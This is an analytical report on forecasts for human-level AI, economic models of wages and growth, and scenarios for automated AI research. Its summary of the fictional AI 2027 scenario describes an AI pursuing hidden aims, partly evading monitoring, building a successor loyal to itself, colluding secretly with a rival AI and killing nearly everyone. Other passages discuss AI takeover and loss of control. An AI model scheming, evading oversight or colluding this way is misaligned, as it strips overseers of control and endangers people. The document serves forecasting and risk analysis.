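Forecasts for human-level machine intelligence range from 2027 to the next century. Some of the spread is real disagreement, and some comes from forecasters answering different questions. They may differ on whether the machine must cost less than a person, and some may be predicting only the automation of AI research, which could come well before machines can do everyone else's work.

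### When machines will match people at a given price

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those invited. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date for the same question was 2060.

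The researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their date was 2116, 69 years after their date for every task. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. Most respondents evidently hadn't worked out a consistent view, so neither date deserves much weight. They also answered before AI agents could do hours of work unaided.

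More recent answers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of experts such as computer scientists and economists, of the general public, and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, the panel considered a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

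- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

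The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Including that chance gives a probability of 40 per cent by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and 60 per cent by 2065, so the year with even odds is somewhere between the two.

The cost limit is generous enough that a system replacing a $60-an-hour employee could cost $300 an hour, excluding the cost of checking its work, and still qualify. This matters less if prices keep falling. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured, the system would cost no more than the employee after about eight months.

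Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect artificial general intelligence sooner, under a definition with four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away. But both 2026 dates were two years later than in the forecasts of a year earlier.

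### Whether automated research will set off an explosion

Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A majority thought the chance was about even or better. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters a more precise question. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, this would mean another millionfold increase in only two years.

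The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups then gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI systems outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, close to the experts' 20.5 per cent. Better-than-human results on day-long research tasks would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many of them already expected such results by 2027.

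The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects.

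METR calls these results only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and in groups this small, one or two people can shift the median noticeably. The deadline is also near, since a two-year period ending before 2029 must begin by about the start of 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, which is less than a tripling.

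Interviews can reveal the reasons behind such numbers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion to them as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people.

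Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most frequently mentioned limit. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

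Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought that progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff said they had watched one predicted obstacle after another disappear. More sceptical interviewees replied that the companies have investors to impress. Academics have their own pressures, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Because these pressures could bias both groups, we can't tell from the split which one is right.

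The 25 participants are also a poor sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so about six in seven did not take part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and referrals. People who dismiss the subject rarely write papers about it or agree to spend an hour discussing it, so the sample probably underrepresents them.

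### Why experts at the same workshop disagreed

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among them that leading companies already used AI to speed up their research, that an intelligence explosion was possible, and that governments should prepare for one. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was.

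Those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. The second camp argued partly that work that is hard to automate will hold back everything else. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case even very fast progress could still depend on people.

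Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each camp can explain away evidence against its view. For example, leading models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. One camp saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Similarly, rising automation could mean that the remaining tasks will be automated faster, or that the easy ones were automated first.

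The participants also disagreed about how capable an AI able to do AI research would be in other fields. Some thought it would be good at almost everything. Others thought it would still need large amounts of data and slow trial and error to learn each new field.

### Dates from inside the companies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes a system that could make a better version of itself when a person told it to, with no further help. This would be self-improvement, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

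Axios points out that such statements also suit Anthropic's brand as the responsible lab. Clark presumably believes the forecast and sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also works for a company that raises money on the expectation of rapid progress.

OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher but has not given a probability of meeting it. Companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors, so a target can be earlier than the date the company privately expects. OpenAI also defined its previous milestone, an automated research intern, and made its own judgment that it had reached that milestone.

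Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extending recent trends. On some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This doesn't independently confirm the other two dates, because Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are coauthors. Other coauthors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, work at universities.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that its members generally expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies had publicly predicted.

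### Revisions since *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has explained its changes of mind more fully than other forecasters have. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 17 per cent and 2029 14 per cent considers 2027 the most likely year but doesn't reach even odds until 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and readers could treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

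The group's later forecasts use two other milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers. A company could reach either milestone while people were still useful to it, because both compare the value of people with the value of AI.

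| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 (whole team) |

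The AI Futures Project made the April change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made the small August change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also wrote that they no longer wanted to rely on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

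The November change was much larger, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the assessment to mean that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

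To get a new date from the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which would be fewer than 400 out of 10,000. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among those futures was February 2027. This procedure is reasonable if the model is sound and the world has turned out to be one of its unlikely cases. If the model is wrong, keeping only the matching runs won't fix it, and Lifland's team had not yet worked out why it had failed.

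They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One method extends the company's staff survey, and another extends its index of how much research Claude leads, which Claude helped to rate. METR says its staff and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. If the total speed-up is nearer the lower figure of 1.4 that Lorica reports, there is much less speed-up for the model to explain.

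Other forecasters changed their views in the same direction, though not all by as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many sceptics remain. So new evidence can change minds, despite what the workshop might suggest, but it has mostly influenced people who already took rapid progress seriously.

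### How earlier forecasts turned out

Expert panels have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was five of the 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. But an earlier study by the institute found that experts had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

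Forecasters again underestimated progress on METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. In November, METR found a horizon of a working week at 50 per cent success. If horizons at 80 per cent success are still about a fifth as long, models have already reached eight hours.

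Professional AI forecasters have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) corrects an earlier expectation that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The revised estimate is around 20 times as long.

Progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent. One member of the team had pushed back a median date for general AI from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. By November, the same group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These forecasts changed too much within a year to be accurate to the nearest year.

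Long-range predictions are harder to score. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both predicted, around 2000, that general AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their prediction looks much better now than it did for most of the years since, and better than Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050. But many people have predicted dates, and readers remember the predictions that turned out well. Good was just as confident when he wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

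The panels underestimated progress on benchmarks, which suggests that their dates for human-level machines are also too late, but does not show by how much. A forecaster who underestimated a programming score could still be right that offices will change slowly, because models do far better on tests than on ordinary work. Of the panel members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74 per cent gave a second forecast of AI's overall impact by 2040 that was within one point of their first on a ten-point scale.

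## Long-run scenarios from each path

The price of human-level machine work determines who uses it and what happens to wages. Whether machines stay near the human level depends on how strong self-improvement is, as does the time people have to adjust if machines go beyond it. Economists have mostly modelled futures in which machines gradually take over human work, while AI companies and forecasters have written more about self-improvement.

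### Cheap machines and the limit on wages

If a machine can do a whole job, employers won't pay a person much more than the machine's cost per accepted result. Suppose a bookkeeper takes four hours to prepare a set of accounts. A machine costs $2 per attempt and $30 to check, and 80 per cent of its attempts pass, so an accepted set costs $40. A client who doesn't prefer a person will pay the bookkeeper at most $40, or $10 an hour. If the $2 running cost fell 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye found it does in a year, the limit would drop only to $9.42 an hour. If another machine could also check each attempt for $1, the limit would drop to 36 cents an hour.

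The bookkeeper could move to work that machines do less cheaply. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages settle when computers can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. People can still find jobs, because each hour they work saves some compute. They earn the most in the task where replacing them would take the most compute, and the value of that compute caps their wage. The economy keeps growing with the supply of compute but wages don't, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and almost all of it goes to the owners of compute.

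Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, reached a harsher result in 2001. In his model, computers raise wages at first, because they do a few jobs cheaply and make the remaining human work more valuable. Once they are cheap enough to replace people generally, wages fall as fast as computer prices do. The growth rate of the economy is

(a + h × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − k − c),

where a is the rate of general technological progress, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights of human labour, computers and other capital in production are h, c and k. Hanson set a at 1 per cent, n at 1.5 per cent and k at 0.5. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. With h at 0.25 and c at 0.02, the economy grows 4.3 per cent a year. When machines replace human labour, h falls to zero, c rises to 0.27, and growth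 jumps to 45 per cent a year.

Wages in this economy could fall below what a person needs to live on. People who owned a constant share of its capital would still get richer very quickly, so the outcome for most families depends on who owns the machines. It also depends on how often customers insist on human service. If they do so often enough to keep h at 0.05, wages rise with output, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

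Restrepo is more optimistic about wages and argues that total wages would end up higher than before human-level AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least as much. The argument fails, as he acknowledges, if AI competes with workers for a resource in fixed supply. Land and energy could be such resources, and a farmer outbid by a data centre for either one couldn't go back to producing what he used to.

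Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs for them, from adding up a spreadsheet to walking over rough ground, and assume that machines steadily take on tasks higher in the ranking. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and their wages fall unless investors build machines fast enough to keep human labour scarce as automation advances.

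| Scenario | What machines can do | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2 per cent a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Reaches 18 per cent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
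| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of hard ones | Slower once the easy tasks are gone | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

These differences depend mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The brain has finite computing power, so a maximum seems likely. Even then, society could keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would let wages keep rising.

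### When a few essential tasks still need people

Growth is much slower if machines can do nearly everything but some essential tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Suppose machines begin to do, in unlimited quantities, the tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

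where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Unlimited machine labour for all thinking work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by about 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

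Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer sector, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. These figures depend on an estimate of which tasks machines took over in the past. Jones and Tonetti made this estimate by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

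*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case Jones presented, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

Korinek and Suh get explosive growth from a version of their model in which machines also do research, but they set σ to 1 there, which removes the weak links. They use a proof from Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models with advanced AI. Output heads for infinity once

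(share of research automated) ÷ ((share of production not automated) × d) > 1,

where d measures how quickly research gets harder. If d is 3, the value implied by Jones and Tonetti's settings, and machines do 60 per cent of research, they need to do just over 80 per cent of production. Wages rise too in this case, because better technology makes the remaining human work more valuable. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that such growth could last only until energy or land ran short.

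Neither value of σ is certain to hold in the future. An estimate from past automation comes from a period when no machine could do most thinking work, and setting σ to 1 implies that unlimited amounts of one product could make up for a severe shortage of another. Weak links could plausibly keep growth slow for the next decade or two. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws that conclusion from an essay by Jones, while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing rapidly. Even with slow growth, the risks could be high. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that damage to a single weak link can be very costly, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI makes everyone rich.

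### Adoption as the slow step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society at the speed of adoption rather than invention. Companies have to turn a new method into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI.

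Economists have found a similar delay in productivity statistics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research on a "productivity J-curve", in which businesses spend heavily on reorganisation and training before any gain appears in the figures. AI could therefore look economically disappointing for years while companies prepare to use it.

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that people often start using AI at work without waiting for their institutions. Genewein and colleagues expect routine thinking work to become a commodity available from many interchangeable suppliers, which would let a new business use AI throughout without reorganising. AI laboratories can also adopt AI much faster than hospitals, as OpenAI did with its agents in the summer of 2026.

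Narayanan and Kapoor are more likely to be right about most of the economy than about AI research. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would delay the benefits of AI there, but it wouldn't slow a feedback loop inside a laboratory unless the laboratory needed revenue from that adoption to buy chips.

### Human-level work that stays expensive

Machines might match people and still cost too much for most uses. This scenario requires the cost of running the machines or checking their work to stop falling while it is still high, perhaps because human-level work needs very large models.

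In Restrepo's model, when compute is scarce, machines take over the tasks that people with a given skill can do in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Their wages dip each time and then resume growing as they move to other tasks, and total wages never fall. The transition is rougher if chips are plentiful but know-how is scarce. Each breakthrough can then suddenly cut some people's wages, while people in the last jobs to be automated earn far more than before until machines can do those jobs too.

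The first buyers of expensive human-level AI would be those who can use one result many times. If a machine costs $500 an hour and takes 2,000 hours to design a better battery, the $1 million bill adds ten cents to the cost of each of ten million batteries. An AI tutor at the same hourly price serves one pupil at a time, so few families could afford it. The technology would therefore go first to drug companies, chip designers, banks, armed forces and AI laboratories, and last to personal services.

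AI laboratories would have an especially strong reason to pay for human-level machines. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so a discovery that saved 1 per cent of it would be worth $500 million. Machines too expensive for ordinary offices could therefore still be worth the price for AI research, and the discoveries they made might then reduce the cost of running them.

High prices may also be temporary. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms will cut the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But they say costs could stay high, because more advanced systems might need far more compute and because each side in a contest such as cyber-defence has to keep buying the best model if its opponent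 does.

### Three outcomes of self-improvement

Anthropic describes three possible futures for the automation of AI research. They differ in how much of the work AI takes over and whether the gains continue.

In the first scenario, progress stalls. Research judgement might not improve with more compute and data, or the supply of chips and electricity might fall short. A stall could also follow one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Today's models would still spread through the economy, and Anthropic expects 100 people to be able to do the work of 1,000. As an early example, it cites Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious security flaws within weeks, faster than people could fix them.

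Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. This is weak evidence, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the automation of AI research will reach its limits.

In Anthropic's second future, AI does most of the research, but people still choose its direction and judge the results. The gains compound, and 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks current trends lead here. The scenario assumes AI keeps getting better at carrying out research and human review doesn't slow it too much. It remains on the hand-designed path because people still decide what to keep. This future could give a small group enormous power, for example by letting a government watch and manipulate a whole population without employing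 many people.

In the third future, AI systems design and build their successors. The pace of progress then depends on the available compute and how quickly the systems find better ways to use it, while people mostly check the work. For progress to keep accelerating on the same chips, AI must learn to choose research directions as well as people do, and the return to research must stay above 1.

Superintelligence doesn't depend on the third future. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

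- Developers could keep scaling up existing methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billionfold in a decade if the trend holds. The route works if ability keeps rising usefully with compute.
- Researchers could find a fundamentally better method, which would matter most if existing methods reached their limits.
- Large groups of AI systems could achieve together what none could alone. This depends on how well they coordinate, since a million copies that make the same mistake are little better than one.
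- AI could improve itself recursively.

Several of these could happen at once, and people could direct any of the first three. Each could run into obstacles. Training data might run out, though systems may generate more through practice in simulations and in the real world. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, even tenfold yearly growth in compute produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI might bring a series of upheavals instead of a single great change, as AI-driven breakthroughs arrive in one field after another.

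### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows the third future month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Its first system, Agent-1, makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI. Early in 2027, Agent-2 makes progress three times as fast as it would be without AI, and Chinese spies steal a copy. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any person, but this only raises the speed to about four times because coding is no longer the main constraint.

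Agent-4, which arrives in September, removes that constraint because it is better than people at AI research itself. Its copies make about a year of algorithmic progress every week, and human researchers can no longer follow the work. Agent-4 has also learned to pursue success at its tasks rather than the goals in its written instructions, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims. OpenBrain's monitoring finds evidence of this but not proof, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

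The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. Agent-5 gains the government's trust and makes a secret bargain with China's AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to a system whose written reasoning people can read, and then builds safer successors, though a handful of people end up controlling them.

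The disaster happens only if research judgement can be automated within months, chips do not become a tight limit, testing misses the flaw, and competition discourages a pause. If the first or second assumption is weakened, the outcome becomes a spurt or Anthropic's second future. A reliable way to detect bad goals would make rapid self-improvement far less dangerous without slowing it.

### What changes with speed

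Faster progress leaves institutions less time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and put it into force. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, AI systems are four times as efficient when the law takes effect as when work on it began. If efficiency doubles every three months, they are 256 times as efficient, and the law may address the wrong problems.

Anthropic notes that some processes, such as elections and long-term drug studies, won't speed up. Most people might therefore notice only gradual change while laboratories changed very quickly. That would give households time to adapt to new products, but it wouldn't help the officials who oversee the laboratories.

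Speed also means that a leading company loses more of its lead by being cautious. If AI progress runs at ten times its present rate, a company that spends three months on safety tests gives a rival that skips them the equivalent of two and a half years of today's progress. A lead of a few months could be large enough to tempt a company or government to use it against others, yet too short for careful testing. Theft can remove the lead altogether, as in *AI 2027*.

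A flaw in one system can also spread to its successors if that system writes their training data, designs their tests or judges their behaviour. If each new generation had a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that testing misses, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 generations would be about 33 per cent. People would have time to notice the damage and go back to an earlier version if those generations took 20 years, but if they took 20 weeks, the flawed system may have trained several successors before anyone understands the problem. Anthropic accepts that today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour could compound in this way until people lose control. It also thinks that well-behaved systems might find better safety methods than people have, or recognise that development should stop.

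Anthropic would like developers to have the option of slowing down or pausing. A pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. An effective pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. Each laboratory would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms treaties, so negotiations would probably have to start well before rapid self-improvement began.
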